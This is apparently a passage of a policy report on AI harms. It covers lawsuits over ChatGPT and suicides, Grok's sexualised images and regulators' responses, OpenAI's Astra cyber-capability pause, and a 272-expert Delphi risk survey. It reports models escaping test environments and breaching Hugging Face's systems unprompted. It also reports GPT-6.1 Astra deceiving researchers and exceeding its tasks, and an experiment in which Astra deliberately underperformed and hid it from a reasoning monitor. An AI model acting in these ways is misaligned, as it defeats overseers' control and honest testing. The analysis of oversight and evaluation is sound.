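The plan came roughly a week after the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Under this theory, called strict product liability, the family does not have to prove that the company was careless.

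More cases followed, and in February 2026 a judge ordered twelve, including Raine, to proceed together. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a judge could take over the group. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five claims over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

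According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. In a memorandum filed with the Superior Court of California, lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs blame design choices such as sycophancy, humanlike mannerisms and a memory that stores intimate details. The April withdrawal did not resolve that complaint, because OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o and the plaintiffs object to how the company designed and tested the product in general.

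In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group representing some of the families, announced three more suits in October. Two are from people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. The third concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The group says he had no history of mental illness and became convinced through philosophical conversations that life was suffering.

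In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, his father says that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A detector built to find explicit talk of suicide could easily miss a conversation like that, so OpenAI's count may leave out some people in danger and include others who are not.

None of the coordinated cases appears to have reached a ruling on the merits by early December 2026. The families' accounts remain allegations, and causation will be hard to prove. But a court can read the whole conversation, hear from relatives and doctors, and consider what else was happening in the person's life, none of which the weekly percentages capture. OpenAI's defence in a different kind of case gives some idea of its position. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU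 Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University was planning and had no duty to warn anyone.

These deaths are far below the thresholds in the frontier rules. Five deaths in five separate conversations could not meet California's single-incident test or OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The lawyers also accuse OpenAI of manslaughter and aiding suicide, but neither crime is on SB 53's list of conduct. But even one death counts as substantial (level 3) on the Delphi rubric, and as a severe impact under the UN principles because it is irreversible.

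Product liability law has no minimum number of victims either. It applies after the harm, but it can still affect releases. The plaintiffs say OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. If a court agrees, every developer will have a strong financial reason to test for the same dangers before release, whatever its safety policy requires.

### Grok and the images on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. They needed only a picture and a few words. Some of the victims were children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images that Grok produced and X spread at 23,000 or more.

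That figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and Vergnolle does not explain how the group calculated it. It is best read as an indication of scale. It counts images, so one child may be counted many times, and it leaves out images of adults. A reliable estimate of the harm would need the number of people depicted and some idea of how widely each image spread, since a picture that thousands of strangers have saved is much harder to remove than one that a single user made and deleted.

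Regulators moved quickly at first. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, began investigating X and xAI on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) reports.

Eleven months on, neither Ofcom nor the Commission has reached a decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator narrowed its case in October to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography without proof of age. This fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it once Ofcom raised it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or £18 million if that is more. It can also ask a court to block a site, but officials said in January that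 the bar for this was high (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*).

xAI announced technical restrictions on image generation in January. They did not work completely. In June the magazine Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and instructions for getting round the restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

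### Whether anyone had to check before release

The rules for frontier models did not cover the images. The images caused no deaths, so they fell outside both SB 53, which took effect during the scandal, and xAI's own policy. Both cover only deaths and financial damage. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights, but sexualised images are not among the four risks they must always assess.

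Laws on online platforms came closer to making these harms a reason to stop a release. Britain's Online Safety Act requires a platform to assess the risk of illegal content on its service, and to do so again before making a significant change to its design. The first assessments were due in March 2025, well before the scandal. Figueiredo reports that Ofcom officials said their case centres on whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok's image editing.

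But this duty applies to X as a platform, not to the separate Grok app, where a user deals only with the chatbot. Ofcom explains that the act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless users can share them with one another on the service. If the images are pornographic, the provider must check users' ages, but that does not protect the person in the picture. The same model could therefore make the same image under different rules, depending on where the user typed the request.

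The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a similar duty on very large platforms, which must assess their systemic risks every year and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. X has published three annual reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. This seems right for images that X's users requested and shared on the platform, but it is less obvious for Grok's standalone app. The Commission has yet to rule on either.

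Data protection law may apply earlier, while a chatbot is being developed. The Information Commissioner's Office is examining how xAI developed and deployed Grok, and whether the company built in suitable safeguards against harmful images. So at least two laws probably required X to look for this danger in advance, and a third may have required xAI to guard against it. Compliance or enforcement failed, or both did. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

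The EU has since added a more direct rule. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act prohibits systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against these images, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). This is a true condition of release, and it applies without a count of victims.

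It is uncertain how much harm the ban will prevent. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Many of the others appeared on pages that offered an undressing tool beside their portrait or biography, or in leftover search results. Most of this harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover pages that lead users to such tools and the misuse of models that anyone can download. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules when it has not enforced those it already had.

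### What made the companies act

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update because of behaviour it saw after release. No regulator had intervened, and the first of the coordinated lawsuits came months later. Withdrawal was also easy, since the previous version was ready and users were complaining about the new one. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would withdraw a model that its customers loved.

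The mental health measures are harder to explain. OpenAI announced its 120-day plan so soon after the Raine suit that the suit probably affected the timing. But in May the company was already researching emotional reliance and had noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The lawsuit may have led OpenAI to set a deadline for work it had already begun.

With Grok, outside pressure clearly mattered more. Ofcom reports that X said it had taken measures after the investigation opened, but public outrage was growing at the same time, and nobody can separate their effects. Money may matter more from now on. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. That is several hundred times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

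## Astra: restricting a model for what it could do

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o and xAI restricted Grok's image tools after the public saw what the models were doing. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on an unreleased model called Astra because of its results in hacking tests. Astra had not harmed anyone, so the case shows how a company responds to a possible catastrophe when the main evidence is a model's measured ability.

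### Four weeks from warning to release

In July 2026, another OpenAI model that was being tested reached the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the incident compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told the model to target Hugging Face. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

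On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. It had also told the US government, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

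Eleven days later, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other Astra jobs. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI expected staff to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

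OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The general public could use it, but OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to later admit more people who defend computer systems.

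On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The Journal reported that in tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and to go beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

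OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra because of what it could do and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The difference matters for severity because a skilled model that follows its instructions is dangerous mainly when a malicious user directs it, while one that exceeds its instructions can do damage even when every user means well.

### What the framework required at the Critical level

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also promised to halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards.

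| Under the 2025 framework | In 2026 |
|---|---|
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | OpenAI promised a revision on 18 August and confirmed the Critical level on 1 September; the revision does not appear to have come out by early December |
| Halt development until the company has specified Critical safeguards | OpenAI paused some training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
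| Sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm during development | OpenAI isolated its test environments, encrypted the model and monitored its use |
| Sufficiently minimise the risk before release | OpenAI judged that it had done so, and released the model two days after confirming the level |

OpenAI missed the first commitment. Whether it kept the second depends on how the framework is read. Fortune (2026) read it as a promise to pause development once a model reached the threshold. On that reading, a partial pause was not enough, and OpenAI restarted its large training run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt never applied, because in early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and by the time it confirmed the level it had chosen safeguards it considered adequate.

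That defence fits the wording, but it leaves the commitment weak, because OpenAI decides both when a model has crossed the threshold and when the safeguards are ready. OpenAI has described in detail the protections it used for Astra, but a general standard published in advance would be more useful to outsiders, because anyone could use it to judge the next model.

The wording may also matter in court, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under the act. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating that law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

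### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI presents the episode as evidence that its system works. Fortune reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns, and Axios thought OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk. Anthropic had withdrawn a broader promise to pause training in February, arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

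OpenAI also published test results for its safeguards. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with the usual cyber safeguards off, Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

A refusal rate of 91.5% is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, a person who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. In practice attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and account checks that could stop an attacker when the model fails to refuse.

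Monitoring is one of those further layers, but OpenAI admits in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, partly because Astra has more control over the written reasoning that monitors read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told each model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI found no sign that Astra does this unprompted in ordinary use. If it did, a test could understate its abilities, and OpenAI concedes that the company probably could not detect this reliably.

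Critics focus on timing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, notes that OpenAI's agents had escaped from test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the announcement, and asks whether the slowdown came too late. OpenAI replies that it had deliberately lowered its safeguards to measure what the models could do, and that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This is a fair defence of its released products but not of its testing. A developer has to lower the safeguards to find out how dangerous a model is, so the test environment has to contain the model before anyone knows what it can do.

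Critics also point to commercial motives. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers. It also reported that some people in the industry traced the pauses to an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. A Critical rating may even attract buyers, since it marks the model as exceptionally capable. These concerns are a reason to have someone else check the test results, though they don't make the results wrong.

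OpenAI has since moved some way towards that. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November, more than two months after OpenAI released Astra, four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began assessing its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains.

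### How strong the evidence of cyber capability is

Astra got a perfect score on one public hacking benchmark, but this is weaker evidence of its ability than it appears, because OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded with a different one that it had memorized. Astra still did much better than Sol on flaws that became public after its training data ended.

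In the most telling tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra real software, a widely used browser and an operating system, and let it work without advice. It found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. Astra took 29 hours to defeat a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to defeat the official release. The operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

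An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware (38%), while Sol solved 34 (15%). But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

One of the two ways to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra succeeded twice in OpenAI's own tests, and outside tests had no success against the best-defended targets. These results do not obviously amount to "many". The rating was therefore a judgement, which the framework allows, and a sensible one, because tests show only what a model managed at the time, and someone with more time or better tools might get more out of it. But people who cite the rating as proof that Astra can break into anything are claiming much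 more than the evidence supports.

### How much damage AI-assisted attacks have done

In Hoffmann and Frase's terms, the Hugging Face incident was a harm event, whereas Astra's abilities alone were only a harm issue. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the slowdown in a public monitor of both incidents and hazards (*OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks*, 2026).

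The July incident also resembles one of the kinds of conduct listed in California's SB 53, a model evading its developer's control. The incident's known consequences were far below the law's threshold. There are no reports of deaths or injuries, and OpenAI gives no figure for the damage in its posts about Astra. On present evidence, the incident would rank low on the Delphi rubric and fall far short of OpenAI's own definition of severe harm.

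Axios reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, and Meta disclosed a similar case.

Deliberate attacks by criminals and states cause large total harm, but AI's share of it is unknown. That share can't be determined from GovAI's worldwide estimate for cybercrime. The FBI's figure for AI-related losses is even less informative about hacking, because about four-fifths of those losses came from five types of fraud, in which criminals deceive people and may never break into a computer.

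The Bybit theft, more than a year before Astra, was large enough to exceed California's financial threshold. A model could cause a catastrophe under California's definition just by making thefts of that size possible without people directing them. No known cyberattack involving AI has come close to OpenAI's much higher threshold.

The catastrophic category is less hypothetical than it was in 2024, when California's lawmakers wrote about models "not yet known to exist". Models with the relevant skills now exist, and some have entered other organisations' systems without permission, but none has caused damage on a catastrophic scale.

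### Biological weapons

The gap between test results and actual harm is wider in biology. OpenAI rates Astra High but not Critical for biological and chemical capability. Astra scored 56% on 322 questions about solving problems in virology experiments, while 36 human experts averaged 22%. It scored 41% on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, well below the 54% that OpenAI counts as strong expert performance.

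Astra passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level, but two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative. It passed one of the three only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, in case refusals hide what the model can do. It passed none of the four tests for the Critical level. OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says it could still change based on studies of whether people do better at laboratory work with a model's help.

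Nobody is publicly known to have killed anyone with a biological weapon made with the help of an AI model, so the case for precaution rests on test scores and the size of the possible harm. An attacker with good advice could still fail in the laboratory. Tests are more direct evidence of the danger from cyberattacks, because a model can carry out the attack itself and a test against real software closely resembles a real attack.

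### Why a capability finding is not a probability

A finding that a model can do something gives an estimate for only one of the steps that lead to severe harm. Suppose that a group planning a severe attack has a 2% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, that the model then has a 50% chance of breaking into a critical system, and that 1% of such break-ins do enough damage to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The chance of severe harm from that group is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

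The total also depends on how many groups try. With ten independent groups, the chance that at least one causes severe harm is about 0.1%, and with a thousand it is about 9.5%. All these figures are invented, but they show how two people who agree completely about Astra's skill can disagree almost a hundredfold about the risk. OpenAI's hacking tests mainly help estimate the 50% figure, whereas experts who give a probability of catastrophe are estimating the probability of the whole chain.

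The framework makes a similar distinction. OpenAI assesses a model's capability in one report and the risk remaining after safeguards in another. For Astra, it concluded that the remaining risk was low enough but did not publish a probability. Better capability can reduce the risk if defenders use it first. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may help people repair software faster than attackers can exploit it. The length of that period and how quickly organisations install the repairs may matter as much as any benchmark result.

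### Why waiting for the harm may be too late

For a regulator, waiting to act until AI-assisted attacks have caused serious damage is often reasonable for ordinary fraud, but less so for rare and very large harms, where the absence of early cases is weak evidence of safety. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 26%, there would be a 5% chance of going ten years without one. GPT-6 Astra has been in public use for three months, which is too short a time for its record to show that such a harm is unlikely.

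The July incident illustrates the problem on a small scale. OpenAI had assumed that the model did not need monitoring and discovered its mistake only after the model had reached another company's systems. The consequences were limited, and OpenAI had time to rebuild its controls. An attack on a hospital network or a power grid might not leave that time, and any lessons would come too late for the people killed. Some technical steps are also irreversible. A company can close an account, but nobody can recall a capable model once other people have its weights, the numbers that make it work.

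The expected-loss rule gives a rough test of when a precaution is worthwhile. A delay that costs $1 billion is justified if it lowers the probability of a $200 billion loss by at least half a percentage point. A few weeks' delay could plausibly do that if it closed a serious security gap. An open-ended halt would have to lower the probability much more, and Anthropic's objection to it would be stronger, because rivals could release similar models with weaker safeguards in the meantime.

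Restricting a model can also cause harm. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including repairs to vulnerable software. Delaying those repairs gives attackers more time to find some of the flaws. Giving testers and defenders access first is a reasonable response to the dangers of both misuse and delay, and OpenAI can widen access later if the restrictions turn out to be too strict.

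## How 272 experts ranked AI risks on one scale

OpenAI's hacking tests measure how well a model performs one step toward a catastrophe. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues instead asked experts to judge how much harm 24 AI risks would do over five years. The risks included cyberweapons, discrimination, fraud and false information. Few earlier surveys had compared AI risks with one another. The experts gave most of the highest ratings to risks of catastrophe, but they rated false information, which already does harm, nearly as high.

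### The panel and its task

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk and governance. Of those who named their employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. About four-fifths of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. The researchers sent 826 tracked invitations, and 163 of the recipients took part. Others joined through a public form or professional networks.

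The three rounds of the Delphi study took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. They rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Each expert judged each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

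### The five highest ratings

These are the results for the top five risks under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
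| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The mean severity scores of the top five risks are so close that their order means little. Their chances of catastrophe differ more. False information scores only 0.05 points below weapons and cyberattacks on mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe is 8.2 percentage points lower.

The two measures differ because the experts expected false information to do more harm in the futures without a catastrophe. Without the points on level 5, the average level is 3.21 for false information and 3.09 for weapons and cyberattacks. The mean also understates how much worse level 5 is. An extra 8.2 percentage points of probability on a $100 billion loss adds $8.2 billion to the expected loss. False information would need an extra 82 percentage points on level 4 to match that, even if every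 level 4 loss were $10 billion, the most that level allows. The chance of catastrophe is the better guide for anyone mainly concerned with the worst outcomes.

The categories also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what a model can do, whether through misuse, accident or the model pursuing the wrong goals. A pathogen designed with AI could belong to both. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

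The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These risks are not independent, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask about their joint probability, so they warn against combining the estimates by assuming independence. That assumption would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more. But if the same few disasters account for most of the answers, the overall chance could be close to the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone.

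### Discrimination and fraud

Neither discrimination nor fraud made the top five, so the mean severity of each is at most 3.44. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, the experts still gave each a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe, which is surprisingly high for harms that consist mostly of separate, modest losses.

The written comments suggest one reason. On discrimination, one expert put 70% on substantial harm, 30% on severe harm and none on catastrophe. Another thought that even with mitigations it would be hard to keep the cost of biased models below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, the study's threshold for a catastrophe. The same yearly figure appears in comments on fraud and cyberattacks, which describe losses as already above it. The comments are anonymous, so they may all come from one person, but at least one expert was clearly adding up diffuse losses.

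For fraud, the level depends on which estimate the expert adds up:

- The $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 would come to about $4.5 billion over five years, which is level 4.
- The Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $6.3 billion a year would come to $31.5 billion, which falls in the gap between levels 4 and 5.
- AI-related complaints made up 4.3% of the losses reported to the FBI. If the same share applied to the $500 billion that GovAI estimates for cybercrime worldwide, the total would be about $21 billion a year and more than $100 billion over five years, which is level 5.

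None of these figures isolates the losses that AI caused. MIT FutureTech asked experts how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk, but did not tell them to subtract what would have happened anyway. One expert asked whether the study meant absolute harm or harm compared with a world without AI, and gave the example of a formula for kidney function that makes some groups of patients less likely to receive a transplant. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients could not get, it is unclear how much of the harm to blame on the formula.

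Vasco Grilo raised a similar objection in a comment under Slattery's post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they hardly changed, AI might be associated with the risks only because people now use it almost everywhere, without having increased them. The study has no comparison without AI, so its results can't settle this question.

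An average can also hide differences in how experts interpret the question. Suppose one of ten experts adds up all losses and is certain they will pass $100 billion, while the other nine consider only a single disaster and see no chance of one that large. The average is 10%, the same as if all ten had answered 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the extremes, and describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, not measured frequencies.

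### The effect of mitigation

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell from about 21% to 12% both for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. It fell from about 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics, and by 8 percentage points, to 9%, for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones.

Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). Better safeguards inside a model would do little to reduce the last three, which depend more on energy use, labour markets and who owns the technology. The figure for environmental harm is less certain than most because it comes from the smallest group of raters.

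Risks with higher ratings had more room to fall, so a large drop does not prove that a risk is easy to reduce. But that cannot explain why competitive dynamics, which started with a smaller chance of catastrophe, fell by about as many points as dangerous capabilities and ended up so much lower. The experts may have thought that a race between companies would be easier to slow than the growth of models' capabilities. One suggested that developers could police each other through a jointly owned insurance company, but was less sure about races between countries.

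Saeri and colleagues described the mitigation scenario only briefly, because a specific budget might have influenced the answers. One expert may therefore have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing system. A panel member objected to the words "cost-effective", arguing that nobody cuts costs on safety at a nuclear plant. The results show that the panel expected moderate efforts to help, but not which efforts the experts had in mind.

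### What worried the panel most

The researchers also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. If every expert had picked three at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

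False information is not among these five, although it ranked fifth by severity. In the study, the term covers falsehoods that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. Separate categories cover deliberate campaigns ("disinformation and influence") and the breakdown of a shared picture of the world ("loss of consensus reality"). An expert worried about AI and truth could have chosen any of the three.

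The largest reported difference between the concern and severity rankings is for overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots. It ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but 20th by severity. One possible explanation is that different people answered the two questions, since only specialists rated the severity of each risk. Another is that the severity rubric has no column for psychological harm, so it might not record the damage if a chatbot left a million people lonelier without injuring them or costing them money.

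The severity ratings could rank a risk too high if the people who study it are more worried than other specialists are about their own risks. The question about concerns reduces this problem because everyone chose from the same list. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities come near the top on both measures, which makes their high position more credible.

### Who should act

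For nearly all 24 risks, the panel gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings. The panel rated users and members of the public as the most vulnerable, but gave the public only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same gap exists in aviation and medicine, where mandatory standards and liability give those in charge a reason to protect everyone else, but AI has few such rules so far.

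Some experts disagreed. One compared regulators to judges, who are not responsible for crimes in the way criminals are. Another argued that holding a general-purpose developer responsible for discrimination is like blaming a knife maker for stabbings. A third thought deployers should answer for privacy, because they decide what data to collect and how long to keep it.

These ratings lend some support to the critics in the EU dispute over whether developers or deployers should deal with discrimination, but they cannot settle it. The study's definition of responsibility combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a contribution to the harm, and a regulator may have the duty without the ability. Saeri and colleagues also think most of the disagreement about responsibility is about values, so more data would not resolve it.

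### How the rubric affects the ranking

The lowest levels of the rubric are easy to exceed. A single death anywhere in the world in five years is enough for level 3. One expert gave minor harm no points because of Adam Raine's suicide. Another found negligible harm hard to imagine, since a lawyer who files a brief with invented cases could cause a $10,000 loss in one lawsuit. These low thresholds push ratings for very different risks towards the middle of the scale, which helps explain why the means are so close.

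The discrimination column has the opposite problem. Systemic discrimination is only level 2, below a single death, and level 4 starts at systemic oppression. An AI system could treat one group unfairly across a whole country's job market for years without reaching level 4 on this scale.

The same bias could reach level 4 through lost wages. If 10,000 applicants each lost $10,000, the total would be $100 million, where level 4 begins. The ratings combined all kinds of harm, so discrimination can still score highly, but perhaps more for its financial cost than for its unfairness. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on one kind of harm that was easy to quantify, such as financial loss. In that case, a system that repeatedly insults or misrepresents a minority but causes little financial loss would score lower.

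The rubric counts losses without subtracting benefits. One expert noted that if a million software engineers who each earn $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the loss would be $100 billion. That would count as a catastrophe even if the rest of society gained more than the engineers lost. Counting only losses makes sense for judging what happens to the victims, but not for deciding whether a technology does more harm than good.

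The top level is also inconsistent. In the financial column it starts at $100 billion, which the rubric calls "economic collapse" although it is only about 0.1% of the world's yearly output. An expert who relied on that description would be estimating something much rarer than one who relied on the dollar figure. In the democracy column, the top level includes authoritarian rule that nobody can remove. Saeri and colleagues suggest this might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths in the same row. They tested the scale on six experts beforehand and recommend a separate Delphi study to agree on a better one.

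### What the thresholds imply about money and lives

The table divides each financial threshold by the matching number of casualties to show how differently these scales treat money and lives. It again takes OpenAI's thresholds as 2,000 people and $200 billion, and it includes a question from the forecasting site Metaculus that Saeri and colleagues cite for comparison.

| Threshold | Casualties | Financial loss | Dollars per casualty |
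|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question | 1,000 deaths | $200 billion | $200 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |
| California's SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI's policy | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Delphi study, start of level 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Delphi study, start of level 5 | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |

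Either casualties or financial damage can meet these thresholds, so they don't set a price on a life, and California and OpenAI also count serious injuries. Even so, OpenAI's figure per casualty is 1,000 times as high as the Delphi study's for a catastrophe. The study's own figure is also inconsistent, falling from $1 million per casualty at level 3 to $100,000 at level 5.

The thresholds differ enough to change which events qualify. An attack that killed 10,000 people would be severe harm for OpenAI and could be a catastrophe in California, but would be only level 4 in the Delphi study. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and hurt nobody would be a catastrophe in the study but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

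Experts gave one answer per risk for all ten kinds of harm, so nobody can tell how much of the headline 21% for weapons and cyberattacks refers to mass deaths and how much to financial losses. Financial losses probably account for much of it, because their threshold is much easier to reach. Reporting the result as a one-in-five chance of a million deaths overstates what the panel said.

### Forecasters and incident databases

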